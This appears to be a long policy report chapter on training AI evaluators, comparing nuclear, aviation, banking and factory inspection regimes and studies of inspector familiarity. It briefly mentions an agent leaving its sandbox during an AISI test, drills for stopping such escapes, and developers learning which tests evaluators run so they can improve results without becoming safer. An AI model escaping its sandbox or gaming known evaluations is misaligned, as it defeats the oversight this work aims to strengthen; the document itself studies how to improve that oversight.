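### Access for people who are already skilled

So far, companies and evaluators have treated skill as something people bring with them. Anthropic lists expertise among the things evaluators need, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Expecting evaluators to arrive with skill is sensible for an assessment, because a beginner with access to every system might not notice problems in any of them.

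The evaluators surely learned something too. METR negotiated better publication terms over time, and its staff now know more about how AI companies operate. But nobody is known to have measured whether any of the evaluators became better at finding faults, and their findings can't show whether they did, just as AISI's couldn't.

Regulators who don't work inside an AI company can learn a little from the published reports. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of the agents' own reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. Trainees would therefore have less than a third of the original passages to practise on. Transluce's planned list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused might be more useful to them, because they could see what experienced evaluators ask for when working inside a company.

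On 28 July, the day before its researchers first arrived at OpenAI, METR also published a guide to investigating AI behaviour after an incident. It covers the questions investigators should answer and the access they might need, so a regulator could use it to prepare its own staff.

### Turning a placement into training

A regulator could pair a junior evaluator with a senior one inside a developer. The junior would first practise on transcripts that the senior has already judged. She could then sit in on the senior's interviews and write down the question she would ask next, before the senior asks hers. After a few weeks, she could pursue one small discrepancy on her own.

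Hosts may dislike this because they would have to vet and supervise Amina as well. If she took one of six expert places, the assessment would also be worse. Suppose she does 30% of an expert's work on average and Ruth spends a fifth of her time teaching. The team then does the work of 5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 5.1 experts instead of 6, and loses about 78 days of expert work over four months. If Amina takes a seventh place instead, the team does the work of 6.1 experts. A regulator should therefore ask for an additional place, and perhaps offer to pay for it.

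Amina could also join a team from METR or Apollo if her regulator has no one like Ruth. The contract would need to be written carefully, because an official who discovers that a company has broken the law may have to act on it, whereas the non-profit has promised to keep the company's secrets. Companies already worry that evaluators' records could end up in court, as a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One did, and they would probably worry more about an official's records.

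An evaluator working inside an AI company should stay long enough to follow at least one fault from its discovery, through the company's objections and repair, to a second test. Six days is too short for a newcomer to learn much about the systems. A month could be enough at some developers, but three or four months would be safer. Evaluators who stay much longer may grow sympathetic to their hosts, which is one reason to rotate them.

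If five companies each took one trainee at a time for four months, 15 people a year could learn this way, enough to staff an entire institute in a small country. Training everyone like this would be too slow for a body the size of AISI, so it should send people who can teach others afterwards.

**Agreeing on what she can take back to the regulator.** Amina could keep two sets of notes. One would contain details of the company's models and systems and stay at the company. The other would describe her own work, such as which questions were useful, what she misread and how Ruth noticed. The company's lawyers could screen this second set before she leaves, under rules agreed in advance. Without such rules, a cautious lawyer might hold back everything, and the regulator would have to rely on her memory.

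She could also turn the lessons into exercises. For example, after learning to check whether test settings match a company's documents, she could plant a similar mismatch in an open-weight model's test files. Her colleagues could then practice this check without learning anything about the host company.

Before Amina leaves for the host company, the regulator should give her a return date, a real evaluation to work on when she is back, and one or two colleagues to teach. Otherwise she would probably lose her new skill or get a job offer from the host or one of its rivals.

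The regulator would also need to check whether Amina's placement had worked. It could test her on an invented company, with a policy document, a folder of logs and a colleague playing an engineer who answers honestly but volunteers nothing. The organisers would hide a few discrepancies and count how many she found in a day. Asking her to find faults in old transcripts would test only part of what she went to learn, because somebody else has already chosen the transcripts. As with staff exchanges, Amina and a colleague who stayed behind could both take the test before and after her placement, with a different invented company each time.

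## How nuclear inspectors are trained and stationed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has regulated civilian reactors since 1975, stations inspectors at nuclear plants. Federal rules entitle them to an office at the plant and the same access as a regular employee. The plant's owner can't ask them to leave, whereas an AI company can ask that of the evaluators in its offices. According to the NRC, some inspectors served in the Navy's nuclear programme, some worked in the industry and others came straight from college. All must qualify before they can do the whole job alone.

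### From the first day to the oral board

The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) gives a recruit with an engineering degree 24 months to qualify as an operations inspector, who checks how a plant is run.

| Stage | Time | What Elena does | What she may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic level | Several months | Studies the agency, reactors and inspection, mostly at her own pace | Small parts of an inspection, under close supervision |
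| Proficiency level | The rest of the 24 months | Takes courses, uses a simulator, studies the rules and works beside inspectors | Go before a board |
| Oral board | About two hours | Explains how she would handle realistic situations | Inspect alone, with routine oversight |
| Refresher training | At least 72 hours every three years | Reviews the technology and returns to the simulator | Keep her qualification |

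Elena spends much of her time on self-study. The NRC's *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023) allows 40 hours for federal nuclear regulations, 34 for the rule on maintenance, 26 for a plant's operating limits and 20 for judging whether faulty equipment can still do its job. For the last topic, she reads at least two recent cases in which plant staff argued that their equipment would still work. She compares the cases with NRC guidance, then discusses with a qualified inspector what questions she could ask to test the arguments. A new AI evaluator could do the same with a developer's past safety arguments.

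Elena also takes a series of courses on her type of reactor. The pass mark in most exams is 70%, and she passes courses without an exam by attending in full and completing the activities. The courses include time in a simulator, a copy of a control room whose panels run on a computer model of a reactor. An instructor can make a pump fail so that she can watch how the temperature, pressure and alarms respond. Nobody would do this for practice at a working plant. She has to recognise when the operators are misreading the reactor, though she isn't learning to operate it herself.

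A trainee inspector completes nine sets of activities on the job, such as reviewing a sudden reactor shutdown and following emergency repairs. According to NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023), her supervisor can let her do limited inspection work once she finishes the basic level.

At least three people sit on a trainee's board, and her supervisor can't chair it. They are supposed to avoid long questions about technical facts and use scenarios to find out what she would do as an inspector. If they find a weakness, she can study and come back, though they can also recommend against another attempt. The chair reports serious weaknesses to headquarters without naming her, so the NRC can tell whether many trainees struggle with the same subject.

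NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025) requires Elena to take 72 hours of refresher training after she qualifies, half of which must include a simulator course. That averages three working days a year, fewer than the five that AISI gives its staff for learning, though the NRC also runs annual training on its inspection process. If she misses the required training and her supervisor thinks her skills have slipped, she has to stop inspecting alone until she catches up.

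The NRC added some of this training in response to failures. A 2005 recommendation by its inspector general led the agency to require operations inspectors to retrain within two years of moving to an unfamiliar type of reactor. Refresher courses now also cover the rule on which changes a plant can make without asking the NRC first, partly because the San Onofre plant in California closed permanently after its new steam generators wore out within about two years.

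### Qualifying by doing the job

In June 2025 the NRC added a separate route for resident inspectors, who are stationed at a plant. The route requires only four courses or course series. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) divides it into a fundamental phase of a few weeks, a basic phase of several months, and an apprentice phase at a site.

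The NRC based the tasks on what two groups of high-performing senior residents and recently qualified residents said the job required. A trainee practises each task with a mentor until she thinks she can do it alone. The mentor then watches her and records "met standards" or "not ready yet", with reasons. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025), mentors should be highly skilled inspectors who want to develop others, and their managers should give them enough time away from their normal work.

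Before a trainee gets a permanent posting, her branch chief watches her do routine work at a plant. Her final assessment takes two to three hours, but she gets the scenarios 30 to 45 days in advance and has to gather evidence and prepare a response. The assessors each mark her separately before discussing the result. This is sensible, because the most senior person's opinion might otherwise sway the others.

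These assessments are much better evidence of skill than attendance. But the NRC evaluates the programme mainly through board results and staff feedback, which can't show how many faults its inspectors miss at a real plant. Hiding some discrepancies in the practice scenarios would help measure this. The NRC also hasn't compared inspectors from the two routes in any publicly known study, although having two routes gives it a good opportunity to do so.

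### Hiring graduates

The NRC also recruits early-career staff through its Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network. According to the NRC, the first 23 scientists and engineers arrived in June 2020 for a two-year programme and began the first of four apprenticeships in different offices that October. A second group started in July 2022. The programme now lasts 18 months and includes three or four apprenticeships. It is open to recent graduates in engineering, physical science or health physics with a grade average of at least 2.95 out of 4, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network Program*.

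Apprentices learn the basics together and then do real work in several parts of the agency, including a regional office if money allows. NRC's *Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network Program* (2023) also provides for mentors and calls on offices to forecast the skills they will need, so that graduates can move into suitable jobs. Someone who has worked in both licensing and inspection will know what each side needs from the other. Four short placements won't qualify anyone as an inspector, so apprentices who want to inspect plants still have to complete Elena's training.

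Innovation News Network's *Achievements of the Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network Program* credits graduates with proposing safety protocols and taking on leadership roles, but the programme selects strong students, who might have done this anyway. Retention would be a more useful measure, because the regulator spends 18 months training each apprentice and needs them to stay, but there seems to be no public figure for it. The report from a workshop of former NRC leaders run by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended expanding the programme.

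Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), began more like AISI, by recruiting people with long experience in the industry. It eventually decided that recruiting this way couldn't meet its needs, because the whole industry was short of skilled people. ONR's *Training nuclear experts of the future* (2022) describes the five-year degree apprenticeships that the regulator introduced in 2019. AI regulators face a similar shortage, but few could wait five years for their first graduates.

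### Inspectors who live near the plant

The NRC's resident inspector programme predates the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, with which people often associate it. In 1974, the NRC's predecessor began a trial of stationing inspectors near plants instead of having them travel from regional offices. The trial suggested that this made better use of their time. The NRC considered putting an inspector in every control room around the clock, but chose full-time inspectors on site. It sent out the first 20 in the 1978 financial year, according to its *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997).

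After the accident, the NRC put more emphasis on checking plants directly. Its action plan included watching routine maintenance for mistakes such as using the wrong lubricant, and inspecting panels for unauthorised wiring. The agency wanted at least two residents at every operating site by 1980 but couldn't afford them all. In 1988 it adopted an "N+1" policy of one more resident at each site than the number of reactors there (NRC, 1999). Today each plant has at least two. The NRC's *Benchmarking* counts 119 residents at 57 locations, about 4% of the agency's staff.

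On an ordinary day, a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' log, watches a test or repair, and checks whether the plant has fixed known problems. She also listens to workers' safety concerns and sometimes comes in at night or on weekends. If something goes wrong, she makes the NRC's first assessment. Much of her work is comparing the plant's records with what is actually there, as Ruth did when she found the wrong token limit in a developer's settings.

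Residents can pass on knowledge of a site in person. At plants that process nuclear fuel, the NRC (2026) typically plans for a new resident to overlap with the old one for about three months. During that time, the new resident can learn things that are unlikely to be in a manual, such as which alarms are usually false and which engineer knows the cooling system best.

### How three years became ten

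The NRC limits how long resident inspectors can stay at one plant, to keep them from becoming too close to the people they inspect. It has raised the limit three times.

| From | Limit | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 3 years | Original limit, to protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving had become expensive, and many residents were leaving |
| 1998 | 7 years | The budget |
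| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

None of the three increases in the limit came mainly from new evidence about inspectors' judgement. In April 1983 the NRC estimated that a forced move would cost a resident about $7,700 on average. The General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, repeated the figure that November. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* reports that the NRC hadn't yet made anyone move because it feared that many would resign. The NRC raised the limit to seven years when it needed to save money on relocations, and the NRC (1998) kept it there for the same reason.

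NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) raised the limit to ten years that September. The agency also opened the job to people with physical science backgrounds, not only engineers, and agreed to let residents work from home for up to three years after a posting so that they don't have to move again right away. In June 2026 it extended the ten-year limit to fuel sites, according to NRC's *Change Notice 26-028* (2026).

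A longer limit may not help much if people leave well before they reach it. In November 1997, when the limit was five years, ordinary residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13. If everyone had stayed the full five years and arrivals had been evenly spread, the average would have been 2.5. The Department of Energy has no limit for its similar inspectors, and most of them stay at one facility for their whole career, but it still struggles to fill the jobs.

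### Too few trainees

Inspectors can leave their posts faster than a regulator can train replacements. The programme lost 11% of its residents in the 1994 financial year and 22.3% in 1997, when 39 left. Twenty-two of the 39 moved to other jobs in the NRC, and only one retired. Good training can increase this turnover, because it produces people whom the rest of the agency wants to hire.

The number of trainees a regulator needs at any time is roughly

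trainees = leavers per year × years to qualify.

If trainees took two years to qualify, replacing 39 residents a year would require 78 people in training at once. The NRC's development programme for residents had admitted only 22 people in its first two classes, and another eight were due to start in January 1998. The agency therefore posted trainees to plants, often within six months of hiring them, and let them finish qualifying there. It also closed a programme for future senior residents because the programme had taken some of the best inspectors away from their sites and left their colleagues with more work.

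Recent audits found a similar risk across the whole agency. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) warned that a third of the staff could retire and that slow hiring was prolonging vacancies. In the 2025 financial year, the NRC expected to lose about 10.8% of its staff, more than in previous years. By June it had hired 105 people, about 172 fewer than in 2024, and was under a hiring freeze that exempted only a few jobs, including resident inspectors. If the 119 residents left at the same rate as other staff, the NRC would have to replace about 13 a year and keep 26 people in training.

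The agency has also reduced the amount of inspection. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, with cuts already approved in 2025, would reduce direct inspection hours by 38%, from 2,012 to about 1,250 a year at a typical site with two reactors. The staff argued that plants had become safer, since the yearly number of events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. The Commission approved significant revisions in the spring, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

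Fewer inspections may be reasonable for safer plants, but they give inspectors less practice. The NRC staff seem to have recognized this problem, since they proposed moving some work from regional inspectors to resident inspectors, partly to maintain the residents' skills. That would leave regional inspectors with even less practice. According to the NRC, the Commission directed in 2026 that regional inspectors get structured refresher training and broader skills so that they could help license new reactors. It is too early to know whether this will make up for the lost inspection work.

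### What the aviation regulator stopped knowing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more on the companies it regulates, letting aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the technical work of showing that a design meets the rules. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, overseen by an FAA office of just over 40 people. The arrangement saves the government from employing thousands of engineers, and for decades it coincided with a steep fall in fatal accidents.

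It failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane had new software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated the nose was too high. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

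Boeing first designed MCAS to move the tail's horizontal surface by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. In 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key engineers responsible for certification and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

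The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA, which had been only slightly involved in certifying MCAS, knew too little about the system to assess independently whether Boeing's certification plan was adequate. The panel recommended checking whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced specialists. An engineer who mostly approves other people's analyses gets little practice doing her own, like the surgical trainees who watched a surgeon operate a robot.

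Delegation wasn't the only cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a more expert regulator might have been deceived too. An official advisory committee that reviewed certification in January 2020 thought the system of delegation was sound and should continue. The committee was probably right about most parts of an aircraft, given how many engineers it would take to replace delegation, but the FAA needed its own understanding of a system that could crash the plane.

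Congress kept delegation and tried to rebuild that understanding. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* of December 2020 requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain decisions on critical systems. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf and give them advisers from its own staff. The law also requires that the FAA's engineers and inspectors get regular training, a curriculum on new technology and, as far as practicable, assignments in different branches. Meeting these requirements won't in itself prove that the FAA would notice another problem like MCAS.

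### What AI regulators could copy

Elena can expect most of what she learns to stay useful for decades. Between 2000 and early 2026, only four American reactors restarted or came online for the first time, while 13 closed. The NRC can therefore spend two years training her. If an AI evaluator trained for that long before running a test alone, several generations of models would be released in the meantime, and the evaluator might qualify on techniques that no longer worked.

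She would also have less to learn from books. Elena spends 40 hours on the regulations and 26 on a plant's operating limits, learning standards that engineers have refined over half a century, and she can usually tell whether a plant has broken them. AI evaluators have some agreed methods but few agreed limits. A set syllabus for them should probably be short, cover statistics, containment and common faults in tests, and be revised at least a few times a year.

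Simulators are the hardest part of nuclear training to copy for AI evaluators. Engineers understand reactor physics well enough to model it, and they can check the model against records from real plants. Operators take their licence exams on simulators that must respond as the plant would, even in an accident. An evaluator who practises on last year's open-weight model can't be sure that next month's frontier model will behave the same way. AISI's staff had plenty of practice with earlier models before the July 2026 incident, and that practice made them too confident that an open internet connection was safe.

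Simulation can still prepare evaluators for the parts of a test they control. They can rehearse stopping a test when an agent leaves its sandbox, repairing a broken tool, or questioning an engineer who leaves out an important detail. The drill can use the real sandbox, alarms and phone numbers, even if the agent is only a script.

The NRC's cybersecurity inspectors are a closer comparison to AI evaluators, because their subject changes faster than reactors do. MeriTalk's *NRC Facing Staffing Issues in Cyber, IG Says* describes a 2019 audit in which the inspector general found that the agency trained existing staff for this work but faced future shortages. The inspector general told the agency to look for gaps in critical skills. Evidently, an elaborate qualification system doesn't ensure that a regulator has enough people with newer skills.

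Several parts of the programme could carry over to AI because they don't depend on the technology changing slowly. An AI institute could let new evaluators earn independence in steps, from checking transcripts to judging a developer's claims. A good programmer might complete these steps in six to nine months, though nobody has tested this. A mentor would watch her do each task and write down why she was or wasn't ready to do it alone. For the last step, three assessors could give her a set of logs and a developer's safety argument two weeks in advance, then mark her response separately. If they planted faults in the logs, they could check which ones she missed as well as judge how clearly she spoke.

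The NRC's treatment of earlier experience would also work well for AI evaluators. A supervisor can excuse a recruit from parts of the training but must document why, and a division director can ask the recruit to take an exam first. Under the EU's code for AI models, by contrast, a PhD or three years of relevant work may be enough to qualify someone. The NRC also lets technical experts who aren't qualified inspectors help with an inspection if a qualified inspector guides them. An AI institute could use a biologist in the same way without first teaching her to run every test.

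Evaluators should get refresher training when new models arrive rather than on a fixed schedule. Before an institute tests a new generation of models, its evaluators could spend a day or two reading early transcripts and repeating a few familiar tests to see what has changed. Similarly, when the NRC changes an inspection procedure, it trains the inspectors who will use it.

All of this takes mentors' time. An institute with 100 evaluators that lost 20 a year and took nine months to train each replacement would have about 15 trainees at any time. If each trainee had a mentor for a fifth of the week, mentoring would take the equivalent of three full-time experts, which an institute that size could manage. A team of six would find it much harder and might do better to send its trainees to a larger institute.

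The 737 MAX case suggests that when a regulator relies on developers' own tests, its staff should still regularly run at least one full test of each safeguard whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as the one that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon. They should do the whole test themselves, from choosing the tasks to reaching the verdict. A developer that changes such a safeguard should have to tell the people who tested it, because in the 737 MAX case telling others at the FAA wasn't enough.

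## Whether familiarity makes inspectors better or worse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now lets a resident inspector stay at one plant for up to ten years. An inspector can learn how a plant works during a long posting, but she may also stop noticing things or come to like the people she inspects. American bank regulators have argued about this tradeoff for years without settling it. Researchers who tracked individual inspectors across factories, restaurants and medical plants have made more progress, because they could compare what different inspectors found at the same place.

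### Examiners who stay with one bank

Three federal agencies examine most American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A new examiner has to earn a "commission" before leading an examination. Earning one typically takes three to five years of courses, tests and supervised work at banks. Much of that work is at small banks, so an examiner who then joins the team at a giant bank still has a lot to learn.

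In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such a team reads the bank's daily, weekly and quarterly reports, meets its managers regularly, and occasionally investigates one subject in depth. An examiner might ask a manager what convinced them that a risky decision was acceptable, and judge the bank partly by how good the answer is. The OCC has often given its teams offices inside the bank, while British regulators mostly work from their own offices.

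The case for these teams is that nobody could understand a bank of that size in a two-week visit. Managers also mention things in conversation that they would leave out of a report, and both sides have reason to be straightforward because they will meet again next month. But an examiner who depends on those conversations may not want to do anything that would make managers less open.

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why the New York Fed's supervisors had done so badly before the financial crisis. Beim's report described "excessive deference to banks", according to Common Dreams (2014). Examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often thought that avoiding confrontation would help, according to Bloomberg News.

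Besides deferring to banks, examiners were afraid of making mistakes or contradicting their superiors, and managers weakened findings through consensus decisions and several layers of vetting. Moving examiners to different banks wouldn't reduce that fear or stop managers from weakening findings. Beim recommended hiring independent thinkers, even if some turned out to be disruptive.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her after seven months, citing her performance. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest, and she had secretly recorded many of their meetings. At a US Senate hearing in November 2014 (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), the chair cited "troubling reports" from former employees and asked whether supervision had gone back to business as usual. Dudley, the New York Fed's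 president, rejected the charge of capture. He said a supervisor was more like a fire warden, who tries to prevent fires, than a police officer.

Beim's account is believable because it came from the supervisors themselves. But he talked to people who already knew their work had failed, and he didn't compare long-serving examiners with newcomers. He showed that there was deference, but not how much of it came from familiarity.

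Senior supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore conducted a similar review of the OCC in 2013. The OCC responded in 2014 that it would set up a formal rotation of examiners and expand its group of lead experts, who compare the same risk across several large banks. These experts can notice when the examiners at one bank have come to accept something that every other team of examiners would question. Bloomberg News later reported that a plan to stop examiners from growing too close to banks had been abandoned under the Trump administration.

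Two bank failures in March 2023 showed that supervision can also fail without supervisors becoming too friendly with the banks. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors hadn't fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and hadn't acted firmly enough on those they found. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Between 2016 and 2022, American banks' assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. The FDIC attributed its failings in supervising Signature Bank partly to a shortage of examiners. Since 2020, an average of 40% of the posts for examining large banks in its New York region had been empty or filled by temporary staff.

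An AI institute could easily face the problem that arose in supervising Silicon Valley Bank. If its evaluators find 31 faults in a developer's safeguards and nobody makes the developer fix them, finding another won't help much.

### Why a returning inspector might find less

Suppose an inspector reports fewer faults on her second visit than on her first. The number she reports is

findings = F × d × r,

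where F is the number of faults at the site, d is the share of them she notices, and r is the share of those she then reports. The site may have improved, which lowers F. She may have grown used to the place, which lowers d, or friendly with the managers, which lowers r. With invented numbers, all three can produce exactly the same fall.

| | Faults present | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Findings |
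|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 10 | 80% | 90% | 7.2 |
| Second visit, site improved | 7.5 | 80% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Second visit, inspector used to it | 10 | 60% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Second visit, inspector friendly | 10 | 80% | 67.5% | 5.4 |

The regulator should be pleased in one of these cases and worried in the other two, but its records would look the same in all three. Familiarity might also help an inspector notice a larger share of the faults, because she knows where they were last time. Counts of findings alone can't distinguish these possibilities, so a study needs something to compare them with.

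| Extra evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A new inspector visits comparable sites, or the same site at another time, after the same number of earlier inspections | Whether the fall comes from the site or from the inspector |
| Later accidents or product recalls | Whether the faults had really gone |
| A checklist or other prompt | Whether inspectors had been overlooking things |
| The inspector's private notes, compared with her final report | Whether she noticed faults and left them out |
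| Faults planted in advance, or an independent repeat of the measurement | How many faults there were to find |

### The same factory with a different auditor

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) is the largest study to separate the effect of the inspector from that of the site. It analysed 16,795 audits of factories that made clothes, electronics and toys for well-known brands. A single auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Its auditors checked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and locked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit.

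Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. Auditors found about 0.9 fewer violations in a second audit than in the first, 2.2 fewer in a third and 2.8 fewer in a fourth, regardless of who was on the team. Teams with at least one member who had been to the factory before found a further 4% fewer, or about 6.2 violations instead of 6.5. The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, so it had no obvious tendency to send returning auditors to factories that were already improving.

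So most of the fall came with repeated audits, and only a small part with the returning auditor. That larger part may well be real improvement, though factories could have learned to hide violations better. The study can't show whether returning auditors noticed less or reported less. Short and colleagues consider both likely, because people tend to look where they looked before and become friendly with managers.

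Restaurant inspections show a bigger difference. In a 2018 study of Florida inspections from 2003 to 2010, Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee found that, in the raw data, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than returning inspectors did on their second visit. Part of the gap arose because some inspectors are stricter than others, but Jin and Lee attributed another part to fresh eyes. The gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited more often.

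An earlier study from Florida suggests that inspectors overlook a lot without meaning to. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state gave them a handheld device listing 1,000 possible ones. Reminders of what to check can't do much about an inspector's friendship with the cook, so the device probably helped mainly by improving attention. The result covers inspectors in general, though, and doesn't show that returning inspectors had been overlooking the most.

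AI evaluators could use the same sort of prompt, a short checklist that appears before they submit a score. It could include items such as reading ten failures and confirming the token limit. Such a checklist takes almost no effort to add, and it would be most useful to someone who has tested five models from the same developer and thinks she knows what the sixth model's logs will look like.

### What happened after the inspector left

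The weakness of counting violations is that nobody knows how many there were to find. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoided this problem by linking US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants to later recalls of the plants' products. If a plant passes its inspections and then has to recall a product, the inspector probably missed something.

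The data covered 4,767 inspections, 2,244 plants and 2,863 recalls between 2000 and 2006. On an investigator's first visit to a plant, a good result predicted a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad one, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017). By the same investigator's second visit, the result no longer predicted recall risk. The risk was also 21% higher after a second visit than after a first, and 57% higher after a third.

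This is hard to explain by improvement at the plants, because plants that had improved should have had fewer recalls. It is less clear whether the investigators noticed fewer problems or excused more of them. In the study's online appendix, Ball and colleagues tested whether investigators who knew a plant were less likely to give it the most serious kind of result. They found no sign of this, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

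Another explanation may be that the plant's managers get to know the investigator. A manager who has twice seen her check the sterilisation records and ignore the supplier contracts knows to keep the records in order. Siemsen similarly suggests that familiarity lets a plant relax its standards. An AI developer could learn just as quickly which tests an evaluator always runs, and might improve its results on those without becoming any safer.

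The appendix also separates two kinds of return visit. In 1,147 visits the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and in 423 another investigator had inspected the plant in between. Ball and colleagues' model gives each kind a coefficient b and multiplies the recall risk by e^b.

| Return visit | Number | Coefficient | Change in recall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the investigator's own last inspection | 1,147 | 0.20 | 22% higher |
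| After somebody else's inspection | 423 | −0.51 | 40% lower |

If this is right, knowing a plant isn't harmful in itself. An investigator who returns after a colleague's visit still knows the plant, but the managers can't count on her being the one who visits, and she can compare the colleague's report with her own memory. The finding of lower risk is based on far fewer inspections, and those plants might have differed in ways the model didn't account for.

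Medical Xpress reports that never sending an investigator back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. The other policy the researchers tried out, avoiding only consecutive visits by the same investigator, would prevent fewer. The 20% estimate may be optimistic, because two-thirds of the inspections were already first visits. If every plant had the same underlying risk, removing the extra 21% and 57% from the repeat visits would prevent only about 8% of recalls. The benefit could be larger because investigators tended to return to plants that make riskier products. Even at 8%, the policy would be a bargain at roughly $20,000 per recall prevented.

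Recalls aren't a perfect measure of quality either. Companies usually initiate them, so a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. Still, recalls reflect the purpose of inspections much more closely than violation counts do.

### Experience of the job

Experience of one site and experience of the whole job seem to have opposite effects. In the factory study, teams found more violations when their longest-serving member had been with the auditing company longer, though each extra year added less than the one before. Using the study's rounded figures, the number of findings changes with years of service t in proportion to

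e^(0.07t − 0.004t²).

By this formula, a team whose most senior member has five years' service finds about a fifth more violations than one whose most senior member has one year. The increase levels off at around nine years. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn tricks, such as how to tell that a factory employs children even when none are there that day.

Training helped as well. The company ran courses on subjects such as national labour laws and how to spot a doctored payroll. Each extra course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, or about one more for every seven courses. A graduate degree made no clear difference, which is some evidence against treating a PhD as a qualification, as the EU's code of practice does. The result doesn't show that a PhD is useless, because nearly all of these auditors already had a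 first degree, and auditing a factory needs less theory than evaluating a model. But it does suggest giving more weight to training in the job itself.

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011), in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, also found that training and experience changed inspectors' verdicts, this time at drug plants. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, gives detailed results for 14,162 FDA inspections of 3,753 plants by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. It measured whether each inspection ended in the most serious result, which requires the plant to respond.

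| Investigator's training or experience | Change in the chance of a serious finding |
|---|---|
| Had taken the course on sterilisation | 26 points higher |
| Had taken the course on inspections before a drug's approval | 22 points lower |
| Had taken the course on active ingredients | 33 points lower |
| Did 10 inspections in the past year instead of 5 | 20 points higher |
| Did 15 inspections in the past year instead of 5 | 24 points higher |

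The effects are so large that I-beam precision would be a mistake here.

The direction of these differences is more believable than their exact size. It is also unclear whether fewer findings mean better inspections. The course on active ingredients may have taught investigators which faults don't matter, or made them too ready to accept a company's explanation. Without later evidence, such as recalls, a change in the number of findings doesn't show whether the verdicts became more accurate.

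The result for recent practice is easier to interpret, since investigators who inspect more often probably get better at it. Inspections from the year before that recent period made no difference or were associated with slightly fewer findings, depending on the statistical model. An AI evaluator who spends a year writing policy would probably need some retraining too.

Individual investigators also differed widely in strictness. After Macher and colleagues allowed for many differences between plants, one investigator was still 44 percentage points more likely than average to give a plant the most serious result. If a regulator replaces a lenient inspector with a strict one, the site's results will get worse even though nothing there has changed.

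### Skilled auditors who reported falsely

Experienced, well-trained inspectors who are new to a site can still write false reports if the truth would cost them their income. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there needed a pollution audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

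Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for particulates, but the true share was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues. So even if every plant the auditors reported was a real offender, they had passed at least 52 of every 59 offenders, or 88%. The reported readings tended to cluster just below the limit, as 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of public programmes, points out. Clumsy measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so the auditors evidently knew which readings would pass.

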